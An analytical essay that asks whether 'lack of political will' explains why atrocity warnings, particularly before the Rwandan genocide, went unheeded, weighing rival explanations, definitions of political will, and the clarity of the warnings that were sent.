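# Does "lack of political will" explain why atrocity warnings go unheeded?

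## Warnings of mass killing and the charge that leaders lacked the will to act

A mass atrocity is large-scale, deliberate violence against civilians; the term covers genocide, crimes against humanity and ethnic cleansing. An atrocity warning is a message to people able to act that mass killing is likely in a named place. Often nobody takes preventive action after a warning, a failure known as the warning-response gap. The usual explanation is that leaders lacked political will. The genocide scholar Gregory Stanton still gives this explanation in *Looking Backward into The Future*, an essay based partly on a 2024 speech. He writes that people commit genocide because they lack empathy, and that the world fails to prevent it because it lacks political will.

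How to get leaders to act on warnings depends on whether they lacked the will. If they understood the danger and did not care enough, the remedy is to make them care, through voters, newspapers and public shame. But shaming them may change very little if they held back for some other reason.

### Who warns, who listens and what they can do

Almost anyone near a crisis can raise the alarm. The Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict, which reported in 1997, listed states, international organisations, charities, businesses, religious leaders, scientific groups and the media as possible sources of warning. Aid and human rights groups are often first because their staff already work there, and the Commission treated any disruption of that work as a danger sign that governments tend to miss. Its other indicators were widespread human rights abuses, increasingly brutal repression, inflammatory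 broadcasting, the stockpiling of arms and sometimes a run of organised killings. The Commission also admitted that such groups can be wrong, because reliable information from remote regions is hard to get and relief agencies and companies have their own agendas. Statistical systems now supplement these observers' reports. *Warning Without Response*, by Monnier, Benett and colleagues, mentions VIEWS, a conflict early-warning system, ACLED, which gathers data on conflict events, and CEWARN, one of several regional mechanisms that African organisations pioneered.

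Presidents rarely receive warnings of mass killing directly. In an April 2002 talk on her book *A Problem from Hell*, the journalist Samantha Power said that before the Rwandan genocide the warnings went no higher in Washington than the State Department's Africa desk, where staff assumed that their superiors would not want to hear them. At the United Nations, a warning from the field goes to the Secretariat, the organisation's civil service. Its officials decide what to put before the Security Council, the body of member states that sets the size and mandate of peacekeeping forces. Leaders accused of lacking will may therefore never have seen the warning, and whether they did needs checking before anyone blames their motives.

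Sending troops is the most extreme of the responses available to governments. They can also keep talking to the leaders in a crisis, send envoys and get the matter onto the Security Council's agenda early. They can impose sanctions, which the Commission saw as a signal, a punishment and a preparation for stronger measures, or they can offer inducements and attach conditions to aid. Even a military response can be small and early. In *Preventive Diplomacy and Ethnic Conflict*, the political scientist Bruce Jentleson (1996) pointed to Macedonia, where a multinational force of about 1,000, later about 1,500, arrived before serious violence had begun and helped keep the Yugoslav wars from spreading there. In the Republic of the Congo in 1993, after more than 1,000 people had died in fighting over disputed elections, mediators from the Organization of African Unity brokered a compromise without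 a foreign army. A government may be unwilling to send soldiers but have no objection to sending an envoy or publicly threatening prosecution, so any claim about will has to name the action that leaders were unwilling to take.

### Rwanda in 1994

The argument about political will is mostly about Rwanda. Hutu politicians had ruled the country since independence in 1962 and had discriminated against the Tutsi, about 15 percent of the population. In October 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front, a rebel army made up mainly of Tutsi exiles, invaded from Uganda, and on 4 August 1993 the two sides signed a power-sharing peace agreement, the Arusha Accords. The Security Council created a peacekeeping force, UNAMIR, on 5 October. According to the United Nations' later independent inquiry, the plan was for 2,548 troops and observers, and the Council left a proposed role in recovering weapons out of the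 mandate. The force's Canadian commander, Roméo Dallaire, had thought he needed 5,000, but *Bystanders to Genocide* (Power 2001) reports that his superiors warned him the United States would never agree to pay for so many. On 6 April 1994 attackers shot down the plane carrying President Juvénal Habyarimana. Within hours Hutu militias and government soldiers had put up roadblocks in the capital, Kigali, and had begun killing Tutsi, as well as Hutu who supported the peace. They murdered roughly 800,000 people in about 100 days. UN headquarters had received explicit warnings months earlier, and the Security Council cut the force in April, when its members knew the massacres were under way.

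The UN's inquiry reported in December 1999 and found a "persistent lack of political will by Member States" to act, or to act assertively enough. Its chairman, the former Swedish prime minister Ingvar Carlsson, told the Council that the lack of political will was the most dangerous obstacle to the organisation's work for peace, according to a United Nations (2000) press release. The report spreads the blame more widely. The political will of member states is one of nineteen headings in its conclusions (United Nations 1999), close to others on weak analytical capacity, the flow of information and organisational problems. The inquiry also found that UN officials had made serious mistakes with the resources they did have.

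### Six reasons for doing nothing

Two years before that inquiry, the political scientist Alexander George and Jane Holl, who directed the Carnegie Commission's work, published *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (1997). The paper gives six reasons why policymakers who receive a warning fail to respond. Examples from other writers illustrate each one.

1. Leaders see little at stake for their own country. An American ambassador to Somalia, whom Jentleson quotes, called the place "not a critical piece of real estate" for anyone after the Cold War.
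2. The signs are equivocal. Mass killing usually happens under cover of a war, and Power, writing in The New York Review of Books in 2002, accepts that some American officials at first had real difficulty telling massacres from ordinary war casualties.
3. The theory for reading the signs is weak. A pile of accurate facts does not give a forecast if nobody knows which combinations of them lead to slaughter. Hehir (2015) makes much the same complaint nearly twenty years later: so many factors can contribute to an outbreak that analysts cannot settle on definite triggers.
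4. People fear raising a false alarm. Power describes observers in April 1994 who saw that the killers were exterminating the Tutsi but avoided the word "genocide", because if they turned out to be wrong they might not get into the next meeting.
5. Officials have too much on their desks. When UNAMIR deployed, the UN's peacekeeping department had a staff of a few hundred and was running seventeen missions with 70,000 peacekeepers.
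6. Leaders fear that a small step will draw them into a large commitment. Eighteen American soldiers had died in Somalia in October 1993, and officials in Washington expected that if other countries' peacekeepers got into trouble in Africa, the United States would have to bail them out.

George and Holl mention "political will" only under the last of these, the fear of being drawn in. The other five hold back even people with good motives. An official who cares a great deal about Rwandans can still misread an ambiguous cable, or have too many others to read to get to it.

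Those who blame will have a good reply to this, and part of it comes from George and Holl themselves. Their 1995 paper, which Jentleson cites, pointed out that whether people detect a signal depends partly on what they expect and on the consequences they would face for recognising it. Taking a warning seriously brings the "penalty" of having to decide what to do, so policymakers are less receptive to news that would force an unpleasant decision. Power is harsher. She argues that American officials used the search for certainty as an excuse for delay, and that those who "did not know" had usually chosen not to. If she is right, some of the ambiguity on record is a product of reluctance, and the reasons on the list are not independent. But an official who could not tell what was happening would leave much the same record as one who preferred not to find out.

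### The will account at its strongest

Those who blame a lack of political will claim that leaders understood the warning and could have acted, but did not care enough to do so. They have argued for all three claims.

The Carnegie Commission held that the problem is less one of early warning than of early action, and that major governments can hardly claim they did not know violence on the scale of Rwanda or Bosnia could happen. Power reports that within three days of the start of the genocide, US diplomats in Kigali had told Washington that well-armed extremists meant to eliminate the Tutsi. By the fourth day, *The New York Times* was reporting that "tens of thousands" of Rwandans were dead. When President Bill Clinton said in 1998 that people like him had not fully appreciated the depth and speed of the terror, she answered that officials could only have failed to appreciate it by ignoring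 press reports, intelligence and their own colleagues' debates. She concedes that for about three weeks the most influential policymakers described the dead as casualties of a civil war, and that they insist they saw it that way. That concession matters because the Security Council cut the peacekeeping force during those weeks.

The claim that leaders could have acted depends on considering options other than sending troops. Power notes that even the keenest interventionists seldom asked for American ground troops. She was shocked that the United States also passed up measures short of force, such as high-level denunciation, threats of prosecution, freezing assets, and jamming the radio station that helped to coordinate the killing. As evidence that action can help, she cites occasions when the United States did act. In 1991 it joined its allies in creating a safe haven in northern Iraq,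 and more than a million Kurds went home. One Rwandan hotel owner credited an American diplomat's telephone calls with helping to keep the militias away from the Tutsi in his building. Power admits that nobody can prove what untried actions would have achieved. A handful of successes chosen after the event also cannot show how often such measures work, but they do make it hard to maintain that nothing could have helped anyone.

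The remaining claim, that leaders did not care enough to act, is the central one. In *The New York Review of Books* Power wrote that the real reason for American inaction was "not a lack of knowledge or influence but a lack of will". She had some authority to say so, having spent three years on the question for her 2001 article on Rwanda, interviewing sixty American officials and reading hundreds of pages of newly released government records. In her account, American leaders believed genocide was wrong but would not commit the military, financial, diplomatic or domestic political capital needed to stop it.

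Power attributes that reluctance to domestic politics. Intervening was obviously risky after Somalia, while staying out did politicians almost no harm at home. Officials who worked on Africa had seen this only months before, when about 50,000 people died in Burundi, the United States did nothing and, Power says, nobody complained. Rwanda drew a similarly muted response in April 1994. No major American newspaper ran an editorial calling for intervention, the Congressional Black Caucus sent the White House two letters, and the President's cabinet never met on Rwanda during the genocide. Two weeks in, Alison Des Forges of Human Rights Watch asked the national security adviser, Anthony Lake, what she could do. He told her that the phones were not ringing and that she should make more noise.

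Power's best evidence is a comparison with Bosnia, which the same administration was dealing with during the Rwandan genocide. Newspaper columnists demanded action in Bosnia every week, and four American diplomats had already resigned in protest. Clinton decided to bomb Bosnian Serb forces in 1995 only after the Senate majority leader, Bob Dole, joined activists and made him feel he was "getting creamed". This is decent evidence that pressure can move a government, but weaker evidence that the absence of pressure explains the inaction in Rwanda, because Bosnia differed in other ways too. It was in Europe, and its war lasted three and a half years, while the genocide in Rwanda lasted a hundred days.

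Power's account needs political will to be changeable, because there would be little point in complaining about its absence if it were fixed. Jentleson, who had worked in the State Department in 1993–94, treated will as a serious constraint, one of five difficulties facing preventive diplomacy, and then asked whether it might be "malleable". Leaders who put off a decision usually assume that waiting will do them no harm. Jentleson argued that in case after case, the burdens and risks grew while leaders waited, the options shrank, and outside powers ended up involved anyway at a worse moment. Leaders who took that seriously might act early out of self-interest, without caring any more about foreigners than before.

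The most radical version of this charge came in 2009 from a Canadian research project, Will to Intervene. Its *Mobilizing the Will to Intervene* identified "the presence of the will not to intervene", rather than an absence of will, among the leaders of Canada, the United States and other democracies, who let partisan calculation and a narrow idea of the national interest decide the matter. The book version, Chalk, Matthews and Barqueiro (2011), drew on interviews with eighty key figures in the American and Canadian responses to Rwanda and to Kosovo in 1999. Power's findings fit this description rather well. The United States led the effort to pull most of the peacekeepers out of Rwanda and then worked to block reinforcements, which took more diplomatic work than mere indifference usually produces.

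But officials can oppose intervention without being callous. Michael Barnett, a political scientist who worked at the US mission to the UN during the genocide, recalled when introducing Power's 2002 talk that he was probably drafting talking points in favour of withdrawal that week. He later concluded that well-meaning people at the UN had believed staying out was right, not merely convenient. There was no peace to keep, and after Somalia they thought the organisation could not survive another failure. Power called this insight eye-opening. It also complicates the claim that leaders lacked will, since these people cared quite a lot, though some of their concern was misplaced.

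Some participants at a Swedish government seminar in June 2000 already thought the problem of political will was overstated, according to SIPRI's *Preventing Violent Conflict* (2000). Participants also raised the problem that policymakers often lack a range of preventive options. More recently, War on the Rocks' *Beyond 'Do Something'* described Rwanda as having become a parable about the consequences of failing to intervene, and called the usual story incomplete. Monnier and colleagues, however, list limited political will among the causes of the gap, alongside institutional inertia and fragmented accountability.

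### What "lack of will" can mean

Part of the disagreement is over what "lack of political will" means. The writers above use the phrase for at least four different conditions, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

In its simplest sense, "lack of political will" means that leaders do not want action taken. The Will to Intervene project found this to be the case, and it fits the Clinton administration, for which staying out of Rwanda was, in Samantha Power's words, "an explicit U.S. policy objective".

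Much more often, leaders want to prevent the killing but want other things more. This describes Power's officials, who thought genocide was wrong but would not give up other goals to stop it. It also describes Jentleson's presidents, who can mount a full campaign for public and congressional support only a few times in a term and save it for matters that seem urgent. George and Holl listed low perceived stakes separately from lack of will, but they would count as lack of will in this looser sense. A critic who uses the term this way can therefore attribute two of George and Holl's six reasons to lack of will, where George and Holl attributed only one.

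A lack of resolve is a separate problem, in which leaders choose a policy, and perhaps announce it, but do not see it through. Jentleson quotes Warren Zimmermann, the last US ambassador to Yugoslavia, who said that NATO did nothing about the shelling of Dubrovnik in October 1991 and that the Serbs learned there was "no Western resolve". The economic sanctions against Serbia were also loudly announced but not seriously enforced at first.

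Sometimes "lack of political will" describes a group that cannot agree. The SIPRI report observes that governments judge the potential for conflict differently because their values, cultures and interests differ, which hampers collective action. Every member of the Security Council might favour some response while no single response has enough votes, or one permanent member might veto the only workable plan. Saying that "the UN lacked will" in such a case attributes a state of mind to a body that does not have one. Jentleson thought critics blamed the UN unfairly because it was the members who lacked the will.

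A narrower definition helps to separate these cases. Strictly defined, political will is committed support among the key decision-makers for a particular solution to a particular problem. Leaders who do not want to act, or who want other things more, withhold their support. Leaders whose resolve fails supported the solution but were not committed to it. A deadlocked Council may have many committed members but no particular solution that they share. The charge that leaders did not care enough concerns withheld support, and it does not follow from a broken threat or a split vote. When writers never specify which condition they mean, the explanation can also become circular, with "lack of will" just another name for the inaction it was supposed to explain.

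There are three other explanations for why warnings go unheeded, besides a lack of political will. The first is that the warning left it unclear what would happen, where, when or how likely it was. The second is that the sacrifices required to act seemed too great or too uncertain, or action seemed too unlikely to work. The third is that organisations expose officials to more blame for acting wrongly than for waiting.

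## How to state the charge so that it could be false

The political will explanation can compete with those three explanations only if some possible evidence would count against it, and people who give it seldom say what that evidence would be. In *Is a Public Early Warning System Necessary?*, a memo for the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Woocher (2011) described the usual argument that good experts and journalists always see the trouble coming, so the real problem must be that decision-makers lack the will to respond. He thought many campaigning and aid organisations still believed this, but he was less sure because he thought the warnings themselves could be much better.

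### The circular version

The political scientist Stephen Saideman objected to this way of arguing in a 2014 blog post about the civil war in Syria. The reasoning he had in mind goes like this:

1. A government received a warning and did nothing.
2. Since it did nothing, it must have lacked political will.
3. It did nothing because it lacked political will.

When "lack of political will" is offered as the cause of inaction, the only evidence for it is the inaction itself, so someone who doubts the explanation has no other fact to check. Explanations of success can be circular in the same way. Saideman asked, "How do you know political will exists?" and answered, "Because that policy you wanted happened."

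It is reasonable to infer a hidden cause from its effect. Doctors infer an infection from a fever, but a blood test can prove them wrong. "Lack of will" is a circular explanation when nobody can describe a similar test that could prove it wrong.

Linn Hammergren, who spent twelve years managing court-reform projects in Latin America, had run into the same problem with foreign aid. In *Political Will, Constituency Building, and Public Support in Rule of Law Programs* (1998), she wrote that political will is "never defined except by its absence", and so it becomes the explanation for every policy that fails. Her own cases suggest that when somebody looks for the will beforehand, its absence does not always predict failure. She found it difficult to name one Latin American government, with the possible exceptions of Colombia and Peru, that had shown much interest in reforming its courts before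 a foreign donor decided to sponsor the work. Most of the projects still achieved more than this lack of interest would suggest. In Costa Rica, it even seems to have helped that the politicians were busy with other things and left the judges alone.

The claim that reform needs political will is empty if success counts as proof of will, and it looks false for several of these countries if will means interest that governments showed in advance. A defender could reply that the donors' money substituted for will, or that will grew once the projects were running. Both replies might be right, and both can be checked, unlike a claim that treats success as proof of will.

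Other critics have mostly complained about what the phrase lets people skip. Reich wrote in *The politics of reforming health policies* (2002) that it reduces policy to the courage of individual leaders and ignores the constraints and risks they face. In *Why demanding ‘political will’ is lazy and unproductive* (2009), Green similarly complained that his fellow campaigners describe a problem, propose a clever solution and then call for will, without asking who is blocking the solution or why. Saideman wanted people to drop the phrase because it "explains nothing".

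The objection defeats a writer whose only evidence is the inaction, but it goes too far when applied to Samantha Power, who also had interviews and government records that could have contradicted her. Whether that evidence supports the will account or one of its rivals is a separate question.

### What inaction leaves open

A simple decision rule makes the problem easier to see. Suppose that a leader acts when

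p × e × L × v > C

Here p is the chance that the atrocity will happen, e is the share of the deaths that action would prevent, and L is the expected number of deaths if the atrocity happens and nobody acts. The quantity v is the weight the leader puts on saving one life, and C is the weight the leader puts on the sacrifices that acting would require, in the same units. All five are the leader's own estimates at the time. Anyone deciding whether to act has to weigh something like these quantities, though real leaders don't do this calculation, and it leaves out some things they worry about, such as making matters worse.

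Multiplying p, e and L gives the number of lives the leader can expect to save. Suppose two leaders have to decide how to respond to a threatened atrocity with L = 500,000. One has a vague warning and puts the danger at 1 in 20, but has a good plan that would prevent a quarter of the deaths. The expected saving is 0.05 × 0.25 × 500,000, or 6,250 lives. The other has an excellent warning and puts the danger at 1 in 2, but has a poor plan that would prevent only one death in forty. The expected saving is 0.5 × 0.025 × 500,000, which is also 6,250 lives.

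If the two leaders have the same amount to lose by acting and care equally about saving lives, they will make the same decision. If both do nothing after a warning, an observer might say that both lacked will, even though a better warning might have moved one to act and a better plan the other.

An observer who overestimates how many lives the leader could expect to save can badly underestimate how much the leader valued each one. Suppose acting would cost the equivalent of a billion dollars, counting money, the risk to soldiers and everything else the leader would have to give up. At 6,250 expected lives, the leader should act if v is above 160,000 dollars, so doing nothing shows only that v is lower than that. A critic who assumes the leader had both the excellent warning and the good plan would put the expected saving at 62,500 lives. The critic would then conclude that the leader valued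 a foreign life at less than 16,000 dollars, when the true figure could be almost ten times as high.

Critics are prone to this mistake because they know the outcome. Woocher (2007) noted in *Early Warning for the Prevention of Genocide and Mass Atrocities* that past genocides tend to look inevitable and their warnings plentiful and precise, although only 26 of the 51 crises that the leading statistical model had marked as dangerous led to genocide or the mass killing of political groups.

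Each account of the warning-response gap corresponds to a different part of the rule. On the will account, v was low. A vague warning lowers p. On the cost account, e was low or C was high. The institution account fits less neatly, because officials who expect blame for a failed intervention may add that blame to C, although it would fall on them and not on the country. Somebody who knows only that the government did nothing cannot tell a low v from a low p, a low e or a high C.

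Also, v means little except in comparison with C, because the decision stays the same if both double. Saying that leaders "did not care enough" therefore means that they cared too little compared with something else, and a critic has to decide what a leader may properly count in C. Most people would allow a president to worry about soldiers' lives, but fewer would allow the same weight to a bad month in the polls. If a critic leaves the polls out of C, the president's inaction implies a lower v, but leaving them out is a moral judgment, and the critic should make it openly.

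Inaction can still be informative when the action was cheap. If an option costs 10 million dollars instead of a billion and would save the same 6,250 lives, a leader who turns it down must value a life at less than 1,600 dollars. This is why Power's argument about measures short of force is stronger than a complaint that nobody sent an army. But cheap measures often achieve less. If the 10-million-dollar option would save only a hundredth as many lives, the threshold returns to 160,000 dollars, and refusing it is no more damning than refusing to send the army.

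### Looking for will before the outcome

The charge avoids circular reasoning if it rests on evidence of will that could exist whether or not the government went on to act. The Geneva Graduate Institute's *The role of political will in state responses to mass atrocity* (2024) describes a doctoral thesis that does this by ranking will on a four-level scale, from token to interventionist, and ranking what states did on another.

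*Defining Political Will* (Post, Raile and Raile, 2010) gives a more detailed method, along with the strict definition of political will as committed support for a particular solution. The paper complains that will had usually been judged in retrospect, with failure taken as proof that it was absent and success as proof that it was present. It defines will as an intention rather than an act, so leaders can have it and still fail. It also divides will into four parts and lists evidence for each, so the method can be tried on the US government in April 1994.

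Their definition starts with a sufficient set of decision-makers, meaning the people whose agreement a policy needs and those who could block it. The investigator identifies them by studying the institutions and factions involved. The set often includes the officials who carry out the policy, because they can quietly obstruct it. It can also change while a policy is being debated. During the health-care debate of 2009 and 2010, supporters of reform needed sixty senators to end debate, and they lost their sixtieth when a Massachusetts seat changed parties. In April 1994 the set depended on the measure being considered. President Clinton could denounce the killers on his own authority, but sending an American force would have required the Pentagon's cooperation and, before long, money from Congress. The United States could therefore have had enough willing decision-makers for one response and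 too few for another.

Those people must also share an understanding of the problem and have it on their formal agenda. Post and colleagues would look for prominent decision-makers discussing the problem often and in similar terms, while rival descriptions fall out of use. That did not happen in Washington in April 1994. The cabinet did not meet on Rwanda, and the most influential policymakers were still calling the killing part of a civil war. The label mattered because people who think they are dealing with a civil war try to arrange a ceasefire, which does little for civilians whom one side is trying to exterminate.

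Commitment is the core of the definition and the hardest part to observe. Post and colleagues admitted that it is often impossible to know what leaders really intend, so they suggested indirect signs, including the incentives leaders face, what their most important supporters want, whether they have made public statements that would be embarrassing to take back, and how much analytical work they have put into the problem. Most of the known incentives in April 1994, such as the memory of Somalia and the lack of public pressure, favoured staying out. But this doesn't show that leaders would have stayed out without those incentives.

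The amount of analytical work may be the most useful sign on the list. An official who cares about the victims but doubts the warning has a strong reason to find out more, which an indifferent official lacks, and requesting an intelligence assessment is much easier than sending troops. A record of whether officials asked questions can therefore help to separate a low v from a low p. The test is imperfect because an overworked official may not ask either, and Post and colleagues warned that governments sometimes study an issue "to death" to look busy. A fair investigator would compare the official's questions about this crisis with those the same official asked about other crises that month.

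Finally, the decision-makers must agree on a solution that could work. Evidence of this includes money, enforcement powers, support from the people who will carry out the policy, and the absence of short-term fixes that everyone knows will fail. In April 1994, American officials agreed on and worked for a policy of withdrawing most of the peacekeepers, but they had no comparable plan for stopping the killing.

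By this definition, the US government lacked the political will to stop the genocide but had plenty of will to do something else. The W2I Project drew much the same distinction with its "will not to intervene". Political will is not good in itself. *Understanding 'Political Will'*, a 2004 appendix to a study of leaders who promoted programmes for the poor, describes a foreign aid agency that was tired of inaction and gave special support to three politicians who had shown strong will, until a visiting political scientist explained that one of them was widely thought to be a psychopath.

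The result is weak evidence of whether American officials cared. They may have lacked a common understanding because the reports confused them, and a plan because nobody could think of one that would work.

A simpler scheme has a similar weakness. *Understanding change as politics not political will* (Pedley 2024), a guide the British government published for people working in foreign aid, summarises Carmen Malena's division of political will into "want", "can" and "must". Leaders want to act when they accept the need for it without being forced. They can act when they have the resources and legal powers and are confident that they and others are capable of it. They must act when pressure makes doing nothing politically damaging.

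In April 1994 the "must" was plainly weak. Historians still argue about the "can", and the will account is about the "want". Separating the three also helps interpret Power's comparison between Rwanda and Bosnia, which shows that a "must" can move a president to act, but not how much he wanted to act in either country.

### Which definition keeps the accounts apart

Post and colleagues' definition of political will requires a potentially effective solution, which makes the will account hard to test. Under that definition, leaders who are convinced that nothing would help cannot have political will, however much they care. A low e then counts as a lack of will, so the cost account is no longer a rival explanation. The definition also requires a common understanding and a sufficient set of decision-makers, so inaction caused by vague warnings or vetoes counts as a lack of will too. An investigator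 could confirm that political will was missing in almost any case of inaction without learning which account was right.

They included effectiveness to exclude leaders who back a policy in public and then withhold the money it needs, but they conceded that the definition would still work without that clause. Removing it would help, but the requirements about understanding and decision-makers would remain. Malena's "can" also makes capacity a part of will, although capacity is easy to set aside in her definition because she names it separately.

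Broad definitions like these help identify what a stalled policy needs. Post and colleagues described how Congress closed surplus military bases in the late 1980s. Nearly everyone agreed that the country had too many, but every closure threatened some town's economy, and that town's representatives would block it. Congress therefore set up a commission to draw up a list of closures, which the President had to accept or reject as a whole and Congress could block only as a whole. The bases closed, though representatives presumably cared as much as before about the voters at home. Anyone who had blamed the delay on a lack of will and tried to shame members into supporting closures would have missed this solution.

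Testing whether leaders cared requires a narrower definition. *Understanding ‘Political Will’* defines will as one person's determination to do and say what will bring about a desired outcome. It explicitly excludes weak administration, shortage of resources, institutional obstacles and opposition from interest groups. A person shows will by spending time, money and political capital on the goal and taking risks for it. A minister who fights for an intervention and loses has shown will, but one who never raises the subject has not, even if others bring the intervention about. The definition applies only to individuals, so nobody has to work out what "the international community" wanted.

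This is the definition that separates the accounts, but it needs one addition. The same appendix lists fourteen things that can make a leader lose determination, including a belief that opponents will win, that the administration cannot deliver, that there is too little money or that other crises are more pressing. A leader who gave up on a plan because it looked hopeless would lack will in the narrow sense, but the cost account would explain why. To avoid this overlap, critics have to judge a leader's determination against what that leader believed about the danger, the plan and the cost. They should put the leader's own estimates of p, e and C into the decision rule, then ask whether the inaction still requires a low v.

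The charge can then be that, by a certain date, a named person believed that mass killing was likely and that a particular action would probably save many lives at acceptable risk and expense, had the power to take that action or press for it, and did neither because other aims mattered more to them. Evidence could refute a charge in this form. For example, the charge might be that senior Pentagon officials in the spring of 1994 believed that jamming the Rwandan radio station would save many lives at acceptable risk and expense, but rejected it because they cared more about other things. A memo in which they doubted that jamming would work would count against this, unless other records suggested that they wrote it to justify a decision they had already made. If the officials had read the broadcasts as ordinary wartime propaganda, the vagueness account would better explain their inaction.

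The institution account is harder to separate, because an official who keeps quiet to protect a career has also put something above other people's lives. One way to tell them apart is to imagine a more caring person in the same job. If that person would probably have kept quiet too, the job explains more of the silence than the official's character does.

We can sometimes test a charge of indifference by seeing what leaders do when one thing changes, such as the information they have. Pedley describes the city council of Guelph, Ontario, whose way of running services favoured better-off neighbourhoods. Most councillors didn't know this, though an outsider might have thought they didn't care about poorer neighbourhoods. When a coalition of residents' groups explained the problem, the council agreed to the funding the coalition wanted. Information was not the only influence, since several officials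 also risked their careers to argue for the change. Still, councillors who change course when they learn the facts were probably not indifferent before. If leaders get clear information and a cheap, workable option and still do nothing, indifference becomes a much better explanation.

### Using the phrase to assign blame

Defenders of the phrase can reply that it was never meant as a theory. When Ingvar Carlsson complained to the Security Council about a lack of political will, he was telling governments that they had failed in a duty. Circularity is no objection to an accusation, since someone can accuse a driver of failing to stop at a red light without trying to explain why the driver didn't stop.

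This is a reasonable reply, but accusations have to meet standards too. The Globalist's *Political Will — And Political “Won't”* (2004), an essay on the world's broken promises, said political will should mean "a person, a policy, a country", and not a scapegoat "by which all are guilty and none are responsible". An accuser should name who failed and what they ought to have done. The accuser must also show that the person could have known about the danger, and that the action had a decent chance of helping and imposed a burden the person had a duty to bear. The standard must be what a careful person would have believed at the time, without knowing that 800,000 people would later die.

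Explaining why leaders failed to act is different from deciding whether to blame them. To explain inaction, we need to know what they believed, but knowing what they should have believed can be enough to blame them. An official who left an urgent cable unread for a week may deserve severe blame for negligence, even if indifference to Rwandans played no part. A leader who didn't care about the victims but had no means of helping them deserves contempt for the indifference and not blame for the deaths.

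Blame also gives little guidance about what to do next. Pedley quotes the political scientist Heather Marquette, who compared talk of missing political will to "a resigned shrug to end a difficult conversation". Many people who use the phrase do recommend something, usually more public pressure on leaders. That recommendation relies on an explanation again, because pressure will save lives only if leaders had a workable option and lacked a motive to use it. Anyone who makes it therefore needs to give evidence that both were true.

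## Checking whether the warning was clear enough to act on

The vagueness account is that officials failed to act because the warning was unclear. Warnings usually leave written records, so this is easier to check than a claim about what leaders cared about. The first step is to collect every message sent before the killing began, with its date, sender and recipient. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum has compiled such a list of the UN's cables about Rwanda. The recipient matters because a clear warning that reached only a junior official is not evidence of what a president understood. The collection should also include reassuring messages, since officials read them in the same weeks as the alarming ones.

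The investigator can then grade each message on six points: place, time, perpetrator, scale, probability and recommended action. Keeping these grades separate is better than adding them into one score, because different responses need different information. A government needs a place and a date to evacuate people, but it can threaten to prosecute the organisers as soon as it knows their names.

Vagueness is a good explanation for inaction if the warnings left out information needed for the response in question, but a poor one if someone with the power to act received a clear message in time and believed it. That person's reply is often good evidence of whether they understood the warning. An official who asks what a cable means may not have understood it, but one who answers that the proposed action is too dangerous probably did.

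### The cable of 11 January 1994

The best-known warning about Rwanda came from Roméo Dallaire, the commander of the UN force there, who sent *Request for Protection of Informant* (Dallaire 1994) to the Secretary-General's military adviser in New York. His officers had just met a man who said he trained the Interahamwe, the militia of the president's party. The man had orders to register all the Tutsi in Kigali, and he suspected this was "for their extermination".

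The cable was most specific about the place and the perpetrators. Dallaire reported that the militia had trained 1,700 men in army camps and scattered them around Kigali in groups of 40. He also reported that the informant could lead peacekeepers to at least 135 hidden weapons. The informant described a recent plan to provoke Belgian peacekeepers and kill some of them so that Belgium would pull out. In April, Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers, and Belgium withdrew the rest.

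The informant said, as an example, that his men were able to kill up to 1,000 Tutsi in 20 minutes, but he gave no total. He was vaguer about timing, and thought that fighting might resume if the political deadlock ended and that violence could come on the day of the ceremonies for the new government or the day after. The genocide began three months later, after the attack on the president's plane, while the deadlock continued. Dallaire gave no probability. He had reservations about the informant's sudden change of heart and could not rule out a trap.

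The recommended action was the clearest part of the warning. Dallaire planned to raid the weapons cache within 36 hours and wanted protection for the informant and his family, but headquarters in New York refused both. The subject line, however, was about protecting an informant, and the word "extermination" did not appear until the sixth paragraph.

Readers also had to decide whether to believe the informant. Dobbs (2014), in *The Rwanda "Genocide Fax"*, used tribunal records and other documents to reconstruct who he was and what he got right. His name was Jean-Pierre Turatsinze, and part of his story checked out within days. On 12 January he showed a peacekeeper about 50 automatic rifles at the party's headquarters, and the next evening he led peacekeepers to three more sites, one with over 100 rifles. It was less reassuring that he offered to move guns from his home to the party building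 so that a raid would find more there, and that he would not show anyone the lists of Tutsi he claimed to have made.

Dallaire's force had no professional intelligence unit, so it sent Turatsinze's reports to Belgian military intelligence in Brussels. The analyst there, Major Hock, judged the information on weapons neither "very reliable" nor "particularly useable". The French embassy in Kigali found the story plausible but pointed out that one of the president's opponents had arranged the contact and might want to discredit him. A Belgian Senate inquiry later criticised Hock for paying too little attention.

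Judges at the international tribunal for Rwanda later accepted that the army had armed and trained the militia from late 1993, but they were not convinced that the purpose then was to exterminate the Tutsi rather than to prepare for renewed war. They also held that predictions which came true in April do not by themselves prove that the informant was reliable in January. This seems right. A cautious reader who believed only what peacekeepers had seen would have known that the ruling party was hiding guns in the capital during a peace process, which was alarming but well short of genocide.

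### Warnings that depended on the war restarting

Dallaire's cable was one of many warnings. The National Security Archive (2014), a research group that publishes declassified records, collected French, American, UN and Belgian warnings going back to 1990. The table lists some of them alongside Dallaire's cable and a January 1994 CIA analysis that histories of the genocide often cite.

| Date | Who gave the warning | What might happen | When, or on what condition |
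|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1990 | French ambassador | "Physical elimination" of 500,000 to 700,000 Tutsi | If Tutsi exiles tried to restore their old rule |
| 1993 | UN human rights investigator | Massacres of Tutsi that might qualify as genocide | Already happening, after rebel advances |
| January 1994 | Dallaire's informant | Extermination of Kigali's Tutsi | Perhaps once the political deadlock ended |
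| January 1994 | CIA analyst | Half a million deaths in the worst case | If the war resumed |
| Early 1994 | Dallaire | "Catastrophic consequences" | After "any spark" |
| 25 February 1994 | Belgian foreign ministry | A "new bloodbath", perhaps genocide | If nobody strengthened the UN force |

These people knew who the likely victims were, and several used the word "genocide" or something close to it. None could give a date, and a reader could take "worst case" to mean unlikely. Most of the warnings were also conditional, predicting mass killing if the war restarted or the peace process collapsed.

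The obvious response to a conditional warning is to prevent the condition, and American diplomats were trying to do that. *The U.S. and the Genocide in Rwanda 1994* (Ferroggiaro, 2004) describes a visit to Kigali in late March by Prudence Bushnell, a senior State Department official for Africa. She told President Habyarimana that his country was losing American money every day he delayed the power-sharing government, and she raised the hidden weapons with him. She had understood a good deal of the warning, but her remedy relied on the cooperation of a president whose own party was arming the militia.

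Habyarimana assured her that he supported the peace agreement, one of several reassuring signals that spring. On 1 April the American ambassador, David Rawson, wrote that the two sides were "inching towards each other", although he feared that the recent calm in Kigali would not hold. In February his embassy had described three ways the army might react to the planned merger with the rebels and the demobilisation of troops: it might accept its new role, the lower ranks might mutiny, or officers might stage a coup. An official in Washington who relied on these cables would have worried about a coup. The embassy had no CIA officer or separate political officer, and it mostly reported on politicians and government officials.

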